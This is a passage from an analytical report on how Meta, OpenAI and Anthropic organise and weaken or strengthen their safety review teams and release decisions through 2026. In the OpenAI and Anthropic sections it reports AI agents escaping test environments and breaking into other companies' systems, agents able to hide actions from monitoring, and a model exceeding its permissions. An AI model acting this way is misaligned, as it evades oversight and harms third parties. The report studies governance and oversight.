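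Zvika Krieger, who directed the Responsible Innovation team until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had also seen self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks. Krieger has some reason to defend the kind of work he used to run, but he agreed that automation could usefully streamline reviews and objected to pushing it too far. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality had to use more AI, as long as people checked it.

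The FTC's clause on privacy reviews does not require a person to carry them out. An automated review could satisfy its wording if Meta kept the required records, and the assessor would judge whether the programme still worked. European users may have more protection, because Meta's headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union, where platform laws are stricter.

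Meta continued in the same direction in October 2025, when it cut jobs in its risk organisation. The company's reason, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, was that technology could now handle routine work. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists product risk programme managers among those affected. Radical Compliance, in *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, puts the number at more than 100 and thinks the teams were probably those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement.

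Michel Protti, the executive who announced the cuts, is one of the compliance officers whom Meta can't remove without the board committee's consent, but the order doesn't protect the staff who work for him. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) explained that by March 2026 Meta had put AI at the centre of the whole review process. He wrote that it finds the relevant legal requirements, fills in documents, catches possible problems during development, and makes experts' decisions better and more consistent. He is best placed to see how the system works, but he is also in charge of it, so his account isn't enough to show whether the reviews have improved.

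Meta still employs more than 3,000 people who work mainly on privacy and has spent more than $8 billion on it since 2019, according to an April 2026 version of its *Privacy Progress Update*. Those totals include engineers who build privacy tools, so they don't show how many people still examine other teams' products.

In August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 US states over alleged harm to children. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), Meta admitted no wrongdoing but must limit teenagers in those states to two hours a day on its platforms unless a parent agrees to more. This default limit lasts for an initial five years, and an independent auditor will check compliance. The states had to go to court to get this direct limit on engagement. In 2020 Meta's integrity staff could not get a broad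 change to ranking approved if it noticeably reduced engagement.

### What outlasts a specialist team

At both companies, the parts that survived were those with written rules and powerful backing. Microsoft's programme depends on its senior executives, who have let it grow so far but could withdraw their support. A federal order requires Meta's privacy review, so the company cannot simply drop it. Microsoft's voluntary programme is easier to end, but it covers a wider range of harms than Meta's review.

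Specialists who move into product groups face the same trade-off as the Google staff who joined DeepMind in 2024. They are closer to the products, but they answer to the people responsible for launching them. Meta's responsible AI researchers may well have learned more about its generative AI products after they joined the group building them.

A specialist in a central team can spend a month on a problem that no product team has asked about, and colleagues who share her concerns can support her if the answer is unwelcome. In a product group, she may have to justify that month to someone who has a product deadline to meet. She is also less likely to notice that two products have the same fault, because she works on only one. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because neither Microsoft nor Meta has published a comparison of its products before and after a team closed, and much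 of the criticism comes from people who lost their jobs or their team.

Discovering new kinds of harm is probably the hardest of these tasks to turn into a procedure. Someone has to type in an artist's name and notice the result before a review form can include a question about whether an image generator copies living artists. Microsoft seems to have recognised this need. In 2025, two years after the company closed the team that had written the memo about Bing Image Creator, its Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme to look for risks that its formal policies may not yet cover.

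## OpenAI: repeated reorganisation of safety teams

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In the summer of 2026, it reorganised most of its remaining safety staff. Like Microsoft and Meta, it kept a review procedure while forming and closing teams. But in the months after the last reorganisation, it twice stopped training its most capable models and held back a new model it had planned to release.

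### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, and the team had four years to work out how to do this for systems far more intelligent than the people supervising them. In one experiment, the team used a small, older model to supervise the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a more capable system. GPT-4 performed better than the smaller model, but worse than it would have if trained on correct answers.

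Such experiments need the same scarce chips that OpenAI uses to train and run its products. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which is much less than 20% of everything it would later have. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that July and 400 units two years later. The team's 20 units would then be 5% of the total. If OpenAI handed out those 20 units evenly over the four years, the team would have received about four by the time it closed in May 2024.

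That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. The refused requests are better evidence than the budget, because a budget below 20% after ten months would not by itself break a four-year promise. Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

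The team very probably got less computing power than its members had understood the promise to mean, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the shortfall without the company's usage figures. The promise was also easy to put off because it had no schedule. The team could not show that OpenAI had fallen behind in any particular month, while a product team that needed the same chips could point to a launch date.

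Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Sutskever had been one of the board members who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and after that the team probably had a weaker advocate among the executives who allocated chips.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted more independence and thought the company's limits on what he could publish had become too tight.

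OpenAI closed Brundage's team when he left and divided its members among other groups. Because he chose to leave, the closure is only weak evidence that OpenAI no longer wanted the team's advice. His complaint about publishing matters more because his team, like Google's Ethical AI team, had few other ways to influence products.

A month earlier, Altman had made the researcher Joshua Achiam head of Mission Alignment. This group of six or seven people was meant to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the group and moved its members elsewhere. The company called this routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business. Achiam became chief futurist, but by August he had left too, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI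 Risk Team* (2026).

None of the three teams could stop a release, so closing them took away no formal power. They worked on questions that had no deadline, such as how to supervise a system that does not yet exist. Executives can always postpone such work, and a review before launch does not replace it.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its safety framework that December and assigned a dedicated Preparedness team the more practical job of testing models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024. Altman advertised the post in December 2025 at a salary of $555,000 and filled it the following February with a recruit from Anthropic.

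The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company reaches decisions about new models. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research that could speed up AI development. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments.

If the tests show, for example, that a model's ability to break into computer networks has reached the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing the model. If the ability reaches "Critical", the company also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even for a model it never intends to release. The advisory group recommends which safeguards to require. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

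The advisory group can therefore only advise, and the board has the power to block a release. OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about two weeks after the Superalignment leaders left. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024) noted that Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

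A committee that meets occasionally relies on information from management, which relies on tests that staff may have to rush. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had cut no corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests took place shortly before the committee was formed, but even a committee with the power to delay the launch would have seen the same rushed results.

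The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and conclude that the change will not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google's framework has a similar allowance. OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

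### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in October 2025 it finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, could have gone to court to stop the change, but they agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

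The non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The committee's chairman cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

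The rule about financial interests requires OpenAI's directors to count the whole harm and ignore the lost profit, so it directly addresses the calculation that leads a company to refuse a worthwhile delay. This is much stronger than anything in the voluntary programmes at Google or Microsoft. But a court would find it hard to establish why a director voted to go ahead, particularly if she could also give a safety reason.

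She may also have two jobs. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners against OpenAI published a year after the agreement, points out that nearly the same people govern the Foundation and the company. All but two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. The second of those two joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before California's deadline for adding one, which the website describes as the bare minimum. Anyone can check the overlap, and it means that most of the people who are supposed to put the mission first also have to answer for the company's value.

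The conditions do give two public officials a continuing interest in how OpenAI makes decisions. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 civic and labour groups asked California to reopen the deal because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware served the company with an investigative subpoena that autumn.

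### Safety staff under a research executive

On 10 July 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. Stan (2026) gives the details in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Stan notes that OpenAI had already put its safety staff under a research leader once in the previous two years.

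The merger put reviewers closer to the people building the models, as Google's transfer of responsible AI staff to DeepMind did in 2024. But one executive now has to deliver both better models and the evidence that they are safe. If these goals conflict, she may choose between them before the Safety Advisory Group hears of the conflict.

Days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The merger came before the attack, so it cannot have been a response to it.

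On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in other teams responsible for subjects such as biology and hacking. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI described the change as part of streamlining the company before selling shares to the public, and Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. Engadget mentions staff cuts, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, found that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

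OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin, who had relied on the story, included the denial in her article and conceded that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

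In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. This could matter for a model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research. The specialist in each area might not be alarmed, while someone who saw both sets of results might worry about the combination. If Jain's office brings the results together, OpenAI has lost little. If she only receives three separate reports, it has lost the group whose job was to compare them. OpenAI's statement describes the reporting lines but doesn't make clear whether her office combines the results.

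ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's share listing could value the company at up to $1 trillion and might take place in 2027. OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, but Anthropic's reportedly rose from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. Falling behind its main rival just before a listing gives OpenAI strong reasons to speed up its releases, which makes it easy to suspect the worst.

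The changes also affected people outside the safety teams. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and chief operating officer left, and the company shut down its video app, Sora. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that in November the company broke up its robotics team and divided the staff between research and product groups. OpenAI seems to have been folding specialist teams into larger groups across the whole company in 2026, which weakens the idea that it singled out its safety reviewers. But losing independence may do more harm to a safety team than to a robotics team, because safety staff may then find it harder to tell their managers that they are wrong.

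### Two training pauses and a shelved release

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, which suggests that commercial pressure had not completely overridden safety review at the company. Axios reported that the pause applied to the latest models OpenAI was preparing to release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*.

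The second pause was broader but shorter. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways out that the company had not known about, and it fixed the faults before resuming training.

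The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

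In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' summary of the story, OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

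Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint than Google's refusal to help a lender choose its borrowers, because Google had not yet built that product. OpenAI's model existed and had a planned release date, and a competitor was growing faster. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article on OpenAI's later proposals for common safety standards, reports that OpenAI said its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did not quantify that disadvantage. The two pauses lasted only two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so shelving the release probably hurt it more than either pause.

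### Whether the incident, the review process or outside pressure was responsible

The Hugging Face incident best explains the August pause. OpenAI had the same framework, advisory group and board committee in June, when it was training and testing models as usual. It changed its practices only after its agents had attacked another company, and its November account dates its stricter requirements to the incident. The September pause followed another, much smaller escape. OpenAI had not stopped all its frontier training after the more serious attack in July, so by September it was evidently quicker to react.

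The review process may still have had some influence in August. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out GPT-6 Astra reaching the Critical threshold for hacking. Under the framework, a model at that level needs adequate safeguards during development, so a pause to strengthen them is roughly what the written policy required. The July attack had given OpenAI an obvious reason to doubt its existing safeguards.

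With GPT-6.1 Astra, the process seems to have worked more as its designers intended. Staff tested the model before release, the results were bad, and the company did not release it. But the incident had changed what counted as a bad result. The 2025 framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking, but not for a tendency to exceed instructions. After July, OpenAI required stronger evidence about how a model behaves throughout training, and it now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day Reuters reported the shelving, argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any large reinforcement learning run.

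So the review process probably stopped the release, but it applied standards that OpenAI had raised because of the incident. Like Microsoft's review forms, the process covered only dangers that somebody had already noticed, and OpenAI noticed this one very publicly in July 2026.

The effect of outside pressure is harder to assess because the pressure began almost as soon as OpenAI disclosed the attack. In early August, 15 states demanded that the company stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it was safe. They also asked it to protect employees who reported wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The timing fits the August pause, but OpenAI also had ample reason of its own to stop, since it did not yet know how many other systems its agents had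 entered. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

The most serious legal action, which California filed on 16 November, came too late to have caused the pauses. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The reported claims concern public nuisance, unfair competition and misleading statements, so the case may never test the conditions of 2025.

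In August, however, OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen such a case, and the planned listing made it more threatening because investors would want to know about a second attack and any lawsuits that followed. A delay that was too expensive in June could therefore have become the cheaper choice in August. On this view, the listing gave OpenAI a reason to be careful as well as a reason to hurry. An executive who cared only about the share price might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as might one who cared only about safety.

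An outsider could not tell these explanations apart without knowing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether management had already decided, and whether the board committee used or threatened to use its power to halt a release. OpenAI's November account attributes the decisions to the company as a whole. It also states that the advisory group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, so it is unclear whether the group reviewed these decisions.

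### Three dismissals and four outside assessors

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what led to the dismissals. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers used this written reasoning to work out what the agents had done in July. The three had been arguing inside OpenAI against new designs that might make models more capable but their reasoning harder to follow. Balesni had taken a proposal on the subject to a senior executive and a board member.

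The company suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. It asked to see their phones and found some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to him. OpenAI's research leaders said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that there had been a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had made public. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

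The researchers deny leaking anything. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although he was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack. He says OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing, and he believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Wang told the Journal that OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

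As with Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google, both accounts could be partly true, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that might settle it. The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, because a reviewer who doesn't know exactly which conversation got a colleague dismissed will probably avoid all such conversations.

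The dismissals came while OpenAI was arranging for outsiders to examine its safety work more closely. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

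If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be told before they discuss anything of substance. An engineer worried about a model would therefore have to let OpenAI know that she was taking her concern to an outsider, weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over such contacts. OpenAI said that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to give them more access over time.

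## Anthropic and xAI: formal safety roles compared with no separate department

OpenAI's safety framework leaves the decision on a new model to its chief executive, under a board committee that can overrule him. At Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, a safety officer must also approve the decision. Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, say it no longer has a working safety team, and Musk says safety is everyone's job.

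### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer puts the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear.

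Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's current models and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They normally tell the board afterwards.

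Because Amodei and the officer both have to approve, the officer seems to have blocking authority, which ethics staff at other companies have rarely had over an important product. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them or for appointing and removing the officer. It also doesn't bar the officer from having commercial duties or owning shares. Meta needs a board committee's consent to remove the officers who run its privacy programme, whereas nothing in Anthropic's policy would stop Amodei from replacing an officer who refused a launch.

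Anthropic's board must itself approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already create. For example, a new model might create a 3% chance of a catastrophe if it were the only one in the world, but raise the chance only from 3% to 3.2% if rivals already sell equally dangerous models. Google's framework allows a similar argument, but Anthropic's policy requires people less involved in the launch to approve it.

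### How employees can report a breach

Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. At least one director must receive any complaint about the officer. The company promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board on all reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

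These channels offer some of the protection that was missing for Dave, the ethics worker who left his job because he feared having to become a whistleblower. But they only cover breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a release is reckless can't use them if the company has followed every step. Each requirement that Anthropic removes from the policy further reduces what employees can report.

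She also needs to know what the company has found. Until July 2026, the policy promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now Anthropic has to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic says some information has become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 200 is less than 4% of the staff.

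### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders

Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to watch over its public mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees could at first choose one of five directors. They now choose four of seven.

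A board majority can dismiss a chief executive, so the Trust has a lot of power in principle, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent model release. The Trust has a direct say over releases only in marginal-risk cases, when both it and the board must approve the Risk Report. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it smaller powers that are easier to use. It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and it gets regular briefings.

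The Trust has less control over the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the two people the policy restrains most also decide which changes reach the board.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The share lapses after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain. Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is a strong check on outside investors but a weaker one on the people who run the company.

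### The end of the pledge to pause

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models become dangerous faster than it can make them safe. The 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version already allowed some flexibility, since if the company could not immediately put stronger safeguards in place, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

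Anthropic had also loosened some details of its safety commitments. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that promise, and that it had published thresholds for when ASL-4 would apply. Shortly before the release, it had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued reasonably that the main danger was outsiders tricking the model, but it made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

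Anthropic dropped the general pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone because the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

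Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that seem to be dramatically speeding up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

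Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. The pressure to cut corners would be greatest in such a race, but Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also judges for itself how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are.

Critics think Anthropic changed the rule because of competition. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI policy group Encode, complains, among other things, that the new policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it lacked adequate assurance about the risks. Anthropic hardly disputes that competition played a role, since its own explanation is about competitors. The company and its critics disagree about whether competition was a good reason for the change.

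Anthropic's argument is persuasive when applied to a long halt in a close race, because a company that falls two years behind may have little influence left. It is much less persuasive when applied to holding back one dangerous model for a month, which would lose Anthropic some sales but would hardly end its safety research. A narrower exception could have allowed Anthropic to avoid a long halt while keeping its pledge for short delays.

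The timing also makes the change look more convenient. Two weeks before the rewrite, according to the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The old rules might soon have constrained the company. Anthropic could reply that it is more honest to change a promise before breaking it than to leave in place one it does not expect to honour.

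In practice, staff have lost something similar to what Google's staff lost when the company dropped its list of banned applications. A reviewer could previously say that the policy required a pause unless adequate safeguards were ready. Now she usually has to persuade the chief executive and the officer that a pause is worthwhile.

### Public goals and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two new requirements. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which the company grades itself. The goals are not firm commitments, and the company can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. Safety staff can cite a dated goal when they need engineers or computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a four-year deadline for its research, but the company set no interim dates for providing the computing power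 it had promised.

One of these goals was for Anthropic to build its own method of getting past the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at least as good as everyone in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find faults. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on biological weapons safeguards. The goal is demanding and fairly specific, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

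The second requirement is Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to go ahead. That signal would be useful to legislators, but publishing a warning does not by itself reduce the risk, and the old policy was at least supposed to make Anthropic stop.

### The pauses of summer 2026

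Anthropic did pause some of its work six months after dropping the pledge. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is roughly 3% of its staff and a larger share of the people who build its products. The engineers' new work still has some commercial value, since customers also want reliable products.

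The new policy probably didn't require these steps, since its remaining promises to delay apply to more capable models. An April amendment had clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The company's actions that summer therefore suggest that it was still willing to slow down after dropping the pledge. Amodei also mentioned in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic had delayed a powerful model, Mythos.

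As at OpenAI, though, an embarrassing incident came first. In misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems. The company initially told Congress that this was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence that the models had bad goals, but later softened this position. The pauses show how Anthropic reacts to a public failure, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a danger that only its own reviewers could see.

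### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others did. It kept that commitment on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR, the non-profit that also examined OpenAI's agents, received company computers, office space and access to internal tools.

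Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access for evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR, in the top tier, is the only evaluator that also has access like an employee's.

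Anthropic can require METR to redact certain kinds of information but cannot veto publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This arrangement addresses one of the complaints about how Google handled Gebru's paper in 2020.

Anthropic employees may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how Anthropic designs its models. Unlike an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list, an Anthropic engineer with doubts about a test can raise them with METR informally.

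The exception for model design could still matter. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had been arguing about designs that might make a model's reasoning harder to follow. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice that the model had become harder to monitor but be unable to learn exactly why.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a regulator can order a bank to change and the bank cannot ask it to leave, whereas METR can only publish and is there at Anthropic's invitation. Still, METR's access gives outsiders much better information than they get from any of the other companies, and a public warning from METR just before a launch would be hard to ignore.

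### The listing and Amodei's promise

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The CBS News report *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so their votes alone cannot make the company release a model sooner.

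Shareholders can sell their shares, which would reduce the wealth of employees who own some. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, including almost $70 billion within a year. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs new models to sell. But it had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could afford to delay a launch for months.

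The company warned investors that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. This affects whether a delay is worthwhile for the company, because it cannot lose more than everything it owns. Once a disaster is big enough to ruin it, any further harm falls on other people. The company's incentive to prevent harm is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, which the policy is mainly about.

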